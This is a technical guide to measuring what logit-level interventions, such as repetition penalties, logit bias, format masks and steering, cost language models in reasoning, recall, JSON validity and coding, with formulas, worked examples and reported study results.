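# How to measure what logit-level interventions cost a language model in reasoning, recall and long tasks

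## What a logit-level intervention is and what counts as a side effect

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is often a whole word, sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A logit-level intervention is any rule that changes or masks those scores during generation without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Developers use such rules to stop a model from repeating itself, ban certain words, force the output into a format that other software can read, embed a watermark, or steer the content.

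These rules take little compute, and a developer can switch them off at any time. But they apply to everything the model writes, including text the developer never had in mind. A penalty meant to stop a chatbot from looping also applies when the chatbot does arithmetic, where it has to repeat digits. Measuring an intervention's side effects means testing how it affects tasks like this, which it wasn't meant to change. A headline benchmark score is often a poor guide, because it can stay the same while a particular ability gets worse.

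### From logits to text

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. Only the differences between logits matter: adding the same number to all of them changes nothing.

At a temperature of 1, the formula uses the logits unchanged. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 at this temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token rises to about 0.91 and the second falls to about 0.07. At a temperature of 2, the four probabilities are roughly 0.49, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.08. Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution and raising it flattens the distribution, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens.

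The software then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Sampled decoding draws at random according to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability until their total reaches p, and drops the rest. Temperature, top-k and top-p also change the model's scores, but it is more useful to count them as part of the baseline, because every run needs some setting for them and a new rule's side effects can only be judged relative to that setting.

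Many current models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text before the final answer. The trace comes from the same softmax as the rest of the output, so a rule on the logits affects it too unless someone confines the rule to the answer. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The model wrote an average of 1,103 tokens per problem in its ordinary short style. When the researchers steered it into long reasoning, it averaged 5,977, so a rule could act thousands of times on a single problem.

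### One penalty, four tokens

In the earlier example, the four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 at a temperature of 1. Subtracting 3 from the first token's logit multiplies its weight by exp(−3), or about 0.05, so the weight falls from 0.70 to about 0.035. The other three weights don't change. The four weights now add up to about 0.335, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.10, 0.60, 0.24 and 0.06.

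The penalty lowers the first token's probability by about 0.60, and the other tokens gain that probability in proportion to what they already had. Each is about three times as likely as before, and the second is still two and a half times as likely as the third. This calculation doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. The penalty does no harm if the second token is a synonym of the first, but it produces an error more often than not if the first token is the right digit and the second is a wrong one.

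A full ban goes only a little further. With the first token at zero, the others rise to about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07.

How much this changes the output depends on the decoding method. Under greedy decoding, the choice switches from the first token to the second once the penalty exceeds the gap between their logits, here about 1.25, and a larger penalty makes no further difference. Under sampling, the first token still appears about one time in ten. Top-p sampling with p at 0.9 keeps only the first two tokens of the original distribution, so the third can never appear. But if the software applies the penalty before it cuts the list, the third token stays in, and the model will write it about a quarter of the time.

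Temperature also changes the penalty's effect. If the software adds the penalty before dividing by temperature, a temperature of 0.5 turns a penalty of 3 into one of 6, and the first token's probability drops to about 0.03 instead of 0.10. Readers therefore can't tell how strong an intervention was if a study reports the size of the penalty but not the temperature.

### The main families

Most interventions in use belong to one of five families. In the formulas below, z is the logit that the model gave the token.

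| Family | Purpose | The token's new logit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias or ban | Make chosen tokens rarer, more common or impossible | z + b (for a ban, b is −∞ or a very low number) |
| Repetition penalties | Prevent loops and recycled phrases | z − f·c − q·[c > 0], where c counts the token's earlier appearances |
| Format masks (constrained decoding) | Guarantee valid JSON, code or another grammar | z if the token keeps the text valid, otherwise −∞ |
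| Watermark bias | Leave a statistical pattern that a detector can find | z + δ if the token is on a secret list for that step, otherwise z |
| Steering with a second model | Shift style, content or skill | z + α·(z_tuned − z_untuned), with both extra logits from smaller models |

The first family is the simplest to try. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a setting, logit_bias, that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the user lists. Values between −1 and 1 slightly change the token's probability, and −100 should ban it. The page also describes two repetition penalties, each ranging from −2 to 2. In the table, f is the frequency penalty, which grows with every use of the token, and q is the presence penalty, which applies in full after one use and then stays constant. Some open-source libraries have a different repetition penalty, which divides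 positive logits by a constant and multiplies negative ones by it.

A mask removes a token no matter how high its logit is, while a penalized token can still rank first if its lead over the others was large enough. Format masks and watermarks change from step to step because the text so far determines which tokens the format allows and which are on the watermark's secret list.

Steering with a second model is the least obvious of the five. Zhang and colleagues used two 1.5-billion-parameter models, an ordinary mathematics model and a version of it with extra training in long reasoning. At each step they subtracted the first model's logits from the second's and added the difference to the logits of the 32-billion-parameter model. The difference represents what the extra training changed, so the large model benefits from that training without being trained itself.

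A logit rule acts after the model's last layer has finished, while other ways of controlling a model act earlier. A prompt changes the input, so the model computes different logits from the start, and it may also fail to follow the instruction. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the logits for every possible text. Activation steering edits the model's internal states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, and the remaining layers process the edited version (its side effects have a separate literature). A logit rule leaves the model's computation at the current step unchanged and can affect later steps only through the token chosen.

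That last property helps evaluators measure side effects. Under greedy decoding, runs with and without the intervention are identical up to the first token flip, which is the first position where the rule changes the output token. An evaluator can find that position and read on from there. Fine-tuning doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because the fine-tuned model differs at every position.

### Intended effects and side effects

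A side effect is a change in an ability that the intervention was not meant to change. Because this depends on the intervention's purpose, an evaluator has to write that purpose down before looking at any results. A repetition penalty is meant to reduce loops, so any arithmetic errors it causes are a side effect. If a developer bans the word "wait" from reasoning traces to make them shorter, a fall in accuracy is a side effect. If a researcher bans the same word to find out whether the model needs it, the fall in accuracy is the effect being measured, and side effects would be changes in other abilities. Side effects can also be improvements, although people seldom look for those.

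The steering experiment had both an intended effect and a side effect. It was meant to improve mathematics through longer reasoning, and across four sets of competition-style problems, the average share that Qwen2.5-32B solved in a single attempt rose from 32.7% to 41.2%. But Zhang and colleagues also found that adding the small models' difference at every step could make the output repetitive, so they left the first 100 tokens unsteered. On AMC23, another competition set, the model scored 57.2% without steering, 62.2% with steering after the first 100 tokens, and 50.9% with steering from the start.

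The strength of the steering mattered even more. Halving it gave 36.6% on AMC23, far below the model with no steering, although one would expect a score between those for no steering and full strength. Raising it by half gave 41.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because the test sets are small and only one model was tested, but a drop of 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. Evaluators should therefore test the strength that will be used in the product and not assume that a milder setting is safer.

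Three abilities are most obviously at stake, and an intervention can damage them in different ways.

The first is coherent reasoning, meaning whether each step of a trace follows from the earlier ones and whether the model catches its own mistakes. If a rule suppresses the words a model usually uses to start a check, the model may skip the check or phrase it differently, and the formula alone is not enough to tell which.

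Factual recall is easier to disrupt than explanation because the answer to a factual question often depends on one or two tokens, such as a surname or a year. If a rule lowers the logits of those tokens, the model may have no other acceptable way to give the answer. In an explanation, it can normally replace a suppressed word with another.

Success on long tasks is the hardest of the three to measure. When a model works through dozens of steps to write code or operate other software, nearly all of them must go right, so an intervention that barely harms any single step can still noticeably reduce success on the full task.

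### Why one changed token can matter

Each token that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Formally, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

A changed token therefore alters every later factor in the product. If a trace should read "x = 12" and the rule makes it read "x = 13", the model will substitute 13 into the next equation, and every later line may be correct algebra with a wrong result. A changed connective can alter the trace just as much, because "so" tends to lead to a conclusion and "but" to an objection.

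Zhang and colleagues ran a control that comes close to isolating the effect of such a word. To test whether length alone explained their gains, they made Qwen2.5-32B keep generating by replacing the token that would have ended its output with "Wait". The average output on AMC23 rose from 835 tokens to 7,990, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.1%. The token limit may explain some of that drop. It was 8,192, so close to the average that many runs probably hit it before reaching a final answer.

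Even rare token changes add up over a long trace. If a rule changes one token in a thousand, a response of 1,103 tokens has about a one in three chance of containing no changes, and a trace of 5,977 tokens has about a one in 400 chance. Nearly every long trace will therefore differ from what the model would have written without the rule.

A changed token doesn't necessarily make the output worse. Most changes probably swap one harmless phrasing for another, and a model can recover from some of the bad ones, especially if it checks its work. Two sampled runs of the same unmodified model also diverge, often within a sentence. Counting changed tokens shows where an intervention could have done damage, but finding out whether it did requires results on actual tasks.

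### Which hosted models still expose these settings

Anyone can apply any of these rules to a model whose weights they can download. On a hosted model, the provider decides which ones users can apply, and providers have been withdrawing these controls. According to documentation current between July and November 2026, users cannot count on being able to set logit bias or repetition penalties on the leading hosted reasoning models.

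Google's guidance is the most explicit. As of 24 October 2026, it listed both penalties, along with temperature, top-k and top-p, as unsupported on its latest general-use Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) for 21 July, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite return an error if a user sets a penalty but silently ignore a custom temperature. The error is much better for an experimenter, because someone whose setting is silently discarded will compare the model with itself and report that the intervention has no side effects. A quick safeguard is to ban a very common token first and check that it disappears from the output.

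Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has closed off most of the same controls. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values produce an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page on an earlier model in the line, requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset, top-p to be unset or at least 0.99 and below 1.0, and top-k to be unset. LiteLLM, an open-source library that translates OpenAI-style requests for other providers, lists neither logit bias nor penalties among the settings that work with Claude.

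OpenAI's position is less clear. On 4 October 2026, its chat reference still described logit_bias and both penalties, with a warning that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, current on 25 November, instructs users to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless they turn reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. The guide gives no instruction on logit bias or the penalties. In July 2025, before the GPT-6 models existed, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed logit bias and both penalties as unsupported on reasoning models. NVIDIA, however, reported in the documentation for a software library that some OpenAI reasoning models accept a presence penalty. A practical way to check whether a particular model accepts these parameters is to send a test request.

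Losing access to token probabilities also limits an evaluator, perhaps as much as losing the bias setting. Without them, the evaluator cannot tell how close another token was to being chosen, and so cannot predict where a penalty would change the choice.

Format constraints are the exception. OpenAI still offers output guaranteed to match a schema on its GPT-6 models, and Anthropic offers the equivalent to most customers on Claude Fable 5.2. This guarantee usually comes from constrained decoding, so outsiders can still study how a forced format affects a leading model, even if they cannot inspect the mask.

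Researchers need open models to study the other families. Most of the published evidence on side effects comes from models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best hosted systems. A larger model might recover from a bad token more often, but it also tends to write longer traces and take on longer tasks, which gives a rule more chances to interfere. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

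## Predict from the formula where the intervention will act

With an open model, an evaluator can work out a lot about an intervention before running any benchmark, because the formula and the model's logits together determine which tokens will change. Repetition penalties are good to practice on because nearly every program that runs open models offers them, their formulas are short, and researchers have measured the damage closely enough to check predictions against it.

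### Why reasoning models get penalties at all

At low temperature, reasoning models tend to loop, repeating the same passage until they hit the token limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often this happens on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, with 20 responses per problem. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs from the larger DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained the same way looped in 37%. Looping was more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, another small reasoning model, looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% at the 20 easiest.

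Raising the temperature removes most loops, but Pipis and colleagues consider it a stopgap. In their tests, the small models at high temperature still wrote much longer traces than the larger model they had learned from.

Each repetition in a loop also makes the next one more probable, and top-p sampling can then make the loop impossible to leave. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that with p at 0.9, a loop token that reaches a probability of 90% becomes the only candidate left. They repeated passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven open models, and 71% to 100% of the passages ended up in this state. None did under sampling with no cutoff. A penalty is the obvious remedy because it lowers the loop token's probability before the cutoff applies.

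### Three formulas

The multiplicative penalty, which most software simply calls the repetition penalty, changes the logit z of every token that has already appeared:

z′ = z / θ if z is positive, and z′ = z · θ if z is negative

The constant θ is above 1, usually between 1.1 and 1.3. The presence and frequency penalties are plain subtractions, with c again counting the token's earlier uses:

presence: z′ = z − q  frequency: z′ = z − f · c

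The multiplicative formula has two branches to fix a bug in early versions, which divided every logit by θ. Dividing −10 by 1.3 gives about −7.7, which makes the token more likely when a penalty should make it less likely. A user reported the problem in 2019, and multiplying negative logits by θ became the accepted fix.

### When the most likely token loses

Take a step where the top token has already appeared and has a positive logit z, while the runner-up is a new token with a logit g lower. The penalty divides the top token's logit by θ and leaves the runner-up alone. Under greedy decoding, the runner-up wins when z/θ < z − g, which rearranges to

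g < z(1 − 1/θ)

Hollows (2026) derived this rule in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*. The table shows the rule applied to a logit of 20, which is realistic because the median top logit was 18.8 on StarCoder2-7B and 24.8 on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, two code models in the study. A gap in logits corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so the last column gives each threshold as odds.

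| θ | Top token loses if the gap is below | The same threshold as a probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.0 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 6 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 28 to 1 |
| 1.3 | 4.6 | 101 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 786 to 1 |

A comma that is 50 times as likely as its nearest new rival survives at θ = 1.1 but not at 1.3. The threshold in logits grows fairly evenly with θ, but the corresponding odds grow exponentially, which helps explain why a slightly stronger setting can do far more damage.

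Hollows checked the rule on StarCoder2-7B with the 164 prompts of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The rule's conditions held at 48,919 positions, where the top token had already appeared and the runner-up hadn't. Over penalty settings from 1.1 to 1.5, the rule predicted which of these positions would flip with a balanced accuracy of 0.999 (the average of its success rates on positions that flipped and positions that didn't). All 27,720 flips went to the runner-up. Hollows had also expected the penalty to affect the model's most confident choices first, but the data refuted this. The formula implies the opposite order, because small gaps fall below the threshold before large ones.

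The multiplicative formula never reverses the order of two logits it modifies, so two tokens that have both appeared can't change places. If the formula changes the greedy choice, the new choice must be a token the text hasn't used yet.

The condition is simpler for the other penalties. A token that has not yet appeared overtakes the top token under a presence penalty when g < q, and under a frequency penalty when g < f · c.

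To use these rules, an evaluator runs the model once without a penalty on a sample of ordinary prompts. At each step the evaluator records the top token, its logit, and the gap to the best token that hasn't appeared, then marks the steps where the gap is below the threshold. Under greedy decoding, the first marked step in each response is where the penalized run will first choose a different token. Later marks are only a guide, because the text will have changed by then. The evaluator then sorts the marked tokens by type. If most are connectives, the model may express the same reasoning in other words, but if many are digits or variable names, arithmetic and code need testing first. Token probabilities are enough for presence and frequency penalties, but the multiplicative penalty requires the raw logits because its threshold depends on z.

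### A penalty with an arbitrary zero point

That dependence on z is a defect. Only the differences between logits matter, so training does not fix where a model's logits sit relative to zero. The effect of the multiplicative penalty still depends on that position.

Suppose the top token has a logit of 20 and a new token has 17. At θ = 1.3, the penalty lowers the top token's logit to 15.4, so the new token ranks first. Subtracting 15 from every logit before applying the penalty leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged, but the two logits are now 5 and 2. The penalty then lowers the first only to 3.8, so that token stays on top.

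Hollows found that the logits of tokens that had already appeared were positive 17% of the time on GPT-2 and 95% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The same setting of 1.3 therefore mostly multiplies logits on GPT-2 and mostly divides them on Qwen.

To measure the effect within a single model, Hollows decoded each of five models twice, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. Each run continued 200 Wikipedia passages by 200 greedy tokens, which gave 40,000 positions to compare per model. With the multiplicative penalty at θ = 1.3, the two runs had different tokens at 58% to 96% of positions. With θ = 1, which switches the penalty off, every token matched, so the software wasn't causing the divergence. Every token also matched with a presence penalty of 1, and with a version of the multiplicative penalty that first converts logits to log-probabilities, which removes the arbitrary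 constant.

The figure of up to 96% mostly reflects how early the first flip comes, not how many of the model's decisions the constant changed. On four of the five models, half of the runs had diverged by position 4 to 10, and once two texts diverge, about 99% of the later positions differ anyway. A flip in open-ended prose also isn't necessarily an error. But the experiment does show that θ = 1.3 has no fixed meaning across models, so you can't infer much about a setting on one model from a result at the same setting on another. Presence and frequency penalties don't have this problem.

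### What the flips cost in JSON and code

JSON and code contain many repeated brackets, commas and quotation marks, so these tokens are penalized almost from the start. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON for 200 real-world schemas (a schema specifies which fields a file must contain). With no penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Most of the valid outputs at 1.3 were for schemas with no required fields, which are easy to satisfy.

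The collapse also appeared in two other widely used programs for running models, where validity fell to 24% in vLLM and 29% in llama.cpp. With llama.cpp's default setting, which penalizes only tokens that appear in the last 64, validity was even lower, at 12%. Only an unpenalized token can displace a penalized bracket, and the shorter window leaves many more tokens unpenalized while still covering the brackets and commas the model has just used.

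The coding results are more worrying, because performance dropped at a setting that barely affected JSON validity. On HumanEval, the same model solved 59% of problems on the first attempt with no penalty and 47% at θ = 1.1, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. That is about 20 fewer problems out of 164, or a fifth of those it had solved without the penalty. JSON validity at 1.1 fell by only three schemas out of 200, which could easily be chance. A developer who checked only the format would have missed the drop in coding performance and approved the setting.

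A likely reason for the difference is that a validity check mostly tests brackets, field names and data types, while working code also has to reuse the right variable at the right moment. Hollows didn't break the failures down that way. However, the number of completions shorter than eight tokens rose from 10 to 23 or 24 of the 164, so some of the failed programs may have been little more than fragments.

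### Why a frequency penalty worsens with length

A frequency penalty is mild on short answers, so tests on short questions will miss the damage it does in long ones. At f = 0.3, it lowers a token's logit by 1.5 after five uses and by 15 after 50. The 15-logit drop cuts the token's odds against an unused token by a factor of more than three million. In a trace of several thousand tokens, a comma or a common digit can pass 50 uses well before the end, and the model can then hardly write it even where nothing else would be correct.

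Ginart, Kodali and colleagues at Salesforce saw this result in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on an AIME question. With a frequency penalty of 0.3 and a temperature of 0, the model repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then did the same with another. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (2025) attributes this to the length of reasoning traces, which the formula doesn't take into account. The same over-suppression also occurs in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes. *In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate frequency penalties worked best, while values of 0.7 or more suppressed phrases and connectives that the task required.

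A presence penalty never grows, so it is safer on long traces, but Chen and Wang show that any capped penalty can leave a loop locked. With top-p at 0.9 and no penalty, a loop token locks once its probability reaches 0.9. A presence penalty of 1 raises that threshold only to 0.961, and a penalty of 2, the highest value OpenAI's interface accepts, raises it to 0.985. Loop tokens often become more probable than that. A frequency penalty that counts only uses within a recent window is also capped. So a penalty on single tokens tends to be either too weak to end an established loop or eventually strong enough to suppress tokens the model needs.

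### The Lempel-Ziv penalty and its sweeps

Ginart and colleagues tried to avoid this by penalizing repeated sequences. Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files, shortens a text by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. Their penalty estimates how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text, multiplies that number by a strength of 0.15, and adds the result to the token's logit. A token that would continue a long, recent repetition compresses well and gets a small deduction. One that hasn't appeared in the last 512 tokens gets a bonus. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the adjustment runs from about −5 to +17 before multiplication. After multiplication, the adjustments for the most and least favored tokens differ by about 3.3 logits, however long the trace becomes.

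The team tested QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with five runs per setting and a limit of 24,000 tokens. They swept temperatures from 0 to 1, multiplicative penalties from 1 to 1.5 and frequency penalties from 0 to 1. They counted a loop only when both a judge model and an exact text search found one.

At a temperature of 0, the Lempel-Ziv penalty raised QwQ-32B's accuracy on GPQA from 0.57 to 0.63 and on AIME from 0.73 to 0.80. The AIME gain is about two problems on a 30-problem exam, so it is weak evidence alone. On GPQA, the model reached 0.61 or 0.62 without the penalty at a moderate temperature, which suggests that the penalty mostly recovered accuracy lost to greedy decoding. R1-Distill-14B stayed close to 0.58 on GPQA across the temperature range with the penalty, while its accuracy without it varied from just over 0.5 to 0.59.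 There were effectively no loops with the penalty.

The sweeps of the standard penalties are more instructive because, at high strengths, these penalties caused the loops they are meant to prevent. The table gives the highest share of responses with loops in each sweep.

| Model and test | Multiplicative penalty | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, GPQA | 86.9% | 59.6% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 90.0% | 86.7% |
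| R1-Distill-14B, GPQA | 45.5% | 26.3% |
| R1-Distill-14B, AIME | 80.0% | 60.0% |

With the multiplicative penalty, loop rates always peaked at θ = 1.5. At 1.1, the best setting in the sweep, loops at low temperature fell to about 4% or less, depending on the model and task. Strong frequency penalties reduced AIME accuracy to zero. Someone who tested only one strength could have reported either that these penalties prevent loops or that they cause them.

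*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) tested eight strengths of a penalty on hesitation words, from 0.5 to 4.0, and reported the best accuracy along with the spread across strengths. The spread is useful, but the best of eight noisy scores will tend to look good even if the penalty does nothing. If each score has a random error of two points (one standard deviation), the highest of eight will on average be nearly three points above the true value. Choosing the strength on one set of questions and reporting the result on another avoids this bias.

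### Measuring how strong an intervention is

The numbers in the formulas can't be compared directly, so evaluators can't tell from the settings alone whether θ = 1.2 is stronger than a presence penalty of 1, and the answer would vary by model. Two measures from information theory provide a common scale.

KL divergence compares the probabilities before and after the rule at a single step. If p is the original distribution and p′ is the changed one,

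D(p′ ‖ p) = Σ_i p′_i · ln(p′_i / p_i)

The result is 0 if the rule changes nothing and grows as the distributions move apart. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. For the earlier four tokens, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, subtracting 3 from the first token's logit gives a divergence of 0.78 nats, and banning that token gives 1.20. Swapping p and p′ would make the divergence infinite for any ban on a token with nonzero probability.

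Log-likelihood cost measures how improbable a text written under the intervention is according to the unmodified model. The evaluator generates the whole text with the intervention on, then uses the unmodified model to score it token by token. This measure includes the effects of earlier flips, which a step-by-step divergence on fixed text leaves out.

Hollows shows how much the arbitrary zero point of the logits matters. On GPT-2 Large, the penalty at θ = 1.3 reduced log-likelihood by 235 nats over 200 tokens. Shifting the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its unpenalized behavior, brought the reduction down to 57 nats. A presence penalty of 1 reduced log-likelihood by 79 nats with or without the shift.

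Neither measure takes account of what the tokens mean, so only task results can show what an intervention does to accuracy.

### Comparing two penalties at equal strength

A penalty that does less damage than another may be better designed, or it may just be weaker. At θ = 1.3, the log-probability version of the multiplicative penalty kept JSON validity at 97%, while validity fell to 23% with the ordinary version. Multiplying a log-probability by θ raises the probability to the power θ, and 0.99 to the power 1.3 is still 0.987. The log-probability version therefore barely changes the probability of a token the model is nearly sure of, including the next token of a loop.

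For each model, Hollows searched for the setting at which the log-probability version of the penalty gave the same repetition rate as the ordinary version. Matching an ordinary θ of 1.1 took a setting of 1.74 on GPT-2 Large and 6.63 on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On six of seven models, no setting up to 10 matched the ordinary penalty at 1.3. The log-probability version appeared to fix JSON output because it couldn't reach the strength at which the penalty breaks JSON.

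Calibration has to use the same kind of text as the test. Hollows matched the repetition rates of the two versions on prose, then tested them on HumanEval. At the pair matched to θ = 1.1, the log-probability version solved 53% of problems and the ordinary one 47%. But on the generated code, 52.4% of tokens were repeats under the log-probability version and 49.2% under the ordinary one, so the version that solved more problems was also the weaker penalty. At two gentler settings, where the match held on code as well, the versions tied.

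Results for DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself"), a newer penalty built into several popular programs, can differ widely between studies that use different models and tasks. DRY lowers the logit of a token only if the token would extend a sequence already in the text, and the reduction grows exponentially with the length of the match. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tuned each penalty on separate development prompts with the same search budget. On three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the share of steps that continued an earlier sequence of four or more tokens was 12.4% with no penalty, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty, 8.3% with a multiplicative penalty and 6.5% with DRY. The share was 12.1% with a placebo that disturbed the logits as often as DRY but ignored repetition, so random disturbance doesn't explain DRY's effect.

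Evidence conflicts on whether DRY reduces capabilities. Weidmann and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct kept its scores under DRY on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and MT-Bench (chat questions). Chen and Wang found that DRY's length-based deduction lowered scores on GSM8K and MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) by 2.5 to 14.2 points in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

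The formula is some reason to take the losses seriously. DRY's default settings subtract 7.5 from the logit of a token that would extend a six-token match, and 13.1 from one that would extend a seven-token match. Worked solutions in mathematics often repeat equations, and an equation can easily be eight tokens long. A larger model may write the line another way, which could reconcile the two results, but neither study tested this.

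Even a large reduction in looping doesn't guarantee better text. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced eight models to keep writing for 16,000 tokens. At a temperature of 1, DRY cut the share of outputs that ended in a loop from 95–100% to 27–38%, but a judge model's quality scores changed by at most 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. Evaluators should compare penalties at settings that remove the same amount of repetition, and measure quality separately.

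### What model developers advise

Alibaba warns users of its Qwen3 models about both greedy decoding and high presence penalties. The model card for NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* tells users not to run the model's reasoning mode with greedy decoding, because of worse performance and endless repetition. For quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision, the card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *Qwen3 8B GGUF* recommends a presence penalty of 1.5 and warns that higher values can occasionally make the model mix languages and slightly reduce its performance. The hosting company Doubleword repeats the warning on its *Qwen3 14B* page and sets the penalty to 1.5 by default.

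One would expect language mixing from the presence formula. A penalty of 1.5 cuts the odds of every word already used by a factor of about 4.5 relative to words not yet used. Late in a long English answer, most of the common English words are penalized, but their Chinese equivalents are not.

The recommended settings have also changed between versions. For general tasks in reasoning mode, AlphaNeural's *Qwen3.5 9B* gives a presence penalty of 1.5, while FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* gives 0 and leaves the multiplicative penalty off too. A user posting as PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, noticed that the card for one Qwen3.6 model lists two different sets of sampling settings for the same mode. "We used the recommended settings" is therefore too vague to describe a baseline. A study that runs Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as their cards recommend compares a penalized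 model with an unpenalized one, and any new rule it tests on Qwen3.5 acts on logits that a presence penalty has already changed.

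## Keep the prompt and the output format the same

A comparison can also go wrong if the prompt or the output format differs between the two runs. This problem underlies a dispute that began in 2024 over whether constrained decoding, which masks every token that would break a required format, makes language models reason worse.

The required format is usually JSON, which stores data in labelled fields. A developer who turns on the mask normally rewrites the prompt too, because the model needs to know which fields to fill in. The model may then have to write its reasoning inside a JSON field instead of as ordinary text. If accuracy falls, the new prompt, the new format or the mask could be responsible.

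### The 2024 study

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of getting an answer from a model. The model could answer in ordinary text, answer in text and then convert the result to JSON, or follow an instruction to write JSON from the start. The strictest option was JSON mode, a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON. The researchers assumed that JSON mode used constrained decoding.

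The reasoning tests included GSM8K and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. The classification tests included DDXPlus, in which the model picks a diagnosis from 49 diseases. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

| Model and test | Ordinary text | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
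| Llama-3-8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, DDXPlus | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions hinder reasoning, that stricter ones generally hinder it more, and that restrictions can help classification by narrowing the possible answers. Some results don't fit that pattern. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B did better in JSON mode than with the instruction alone, and on Last Letter, Gemini did better with the JSON instruction than in ordinary text.

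The researchers also found a more specific cause for GPT-3.5 Turbo's collapse on Last Letter. Every one of its JSON-mode responses put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before it reasoned. The collapse is therefore weak evidence on whether a mask harms reasoning, and a mask that required the reasoning field first would have prevented it.

### The reply: different prompts

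Will Kurt's main objection, in *Say What You Mean*, is that the text prompt for Last Letter showed Llama-3-8B how to present its answer, while the JSON-mode prompt gave only the instruction "You must use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the fields. Kurt works at .txt, which develops structured-generation software, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but anyone can check his objection because Tam's team published its prompts and outputs.

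Kurt wrote a new prompt that described the JSON fields and included a worked example, then ran it with and without the mask. Llama-3-8B scored 73% on Last Letter without the mask and 77% with it. It also scored slightly higher with the mask on GSM8K (78% against 77%) and on Shuffled Objects (44% against 41%), which tests whether a model can keep track of a series of swaps. These differences are small, amounting to six questions out of 150 on Last Letter. The Last Letter mask also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which gives the model a little help beyond the format.

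In his other runs, which used ordinary text, the mask raised accuracy on Last Letter from 65% to 68%. It also raised accuracy in JSON, but comparing the masked text run (68%) with the unmasked JSON run (73%) would wrongly suggest that the mask lowered accuracy by five points.

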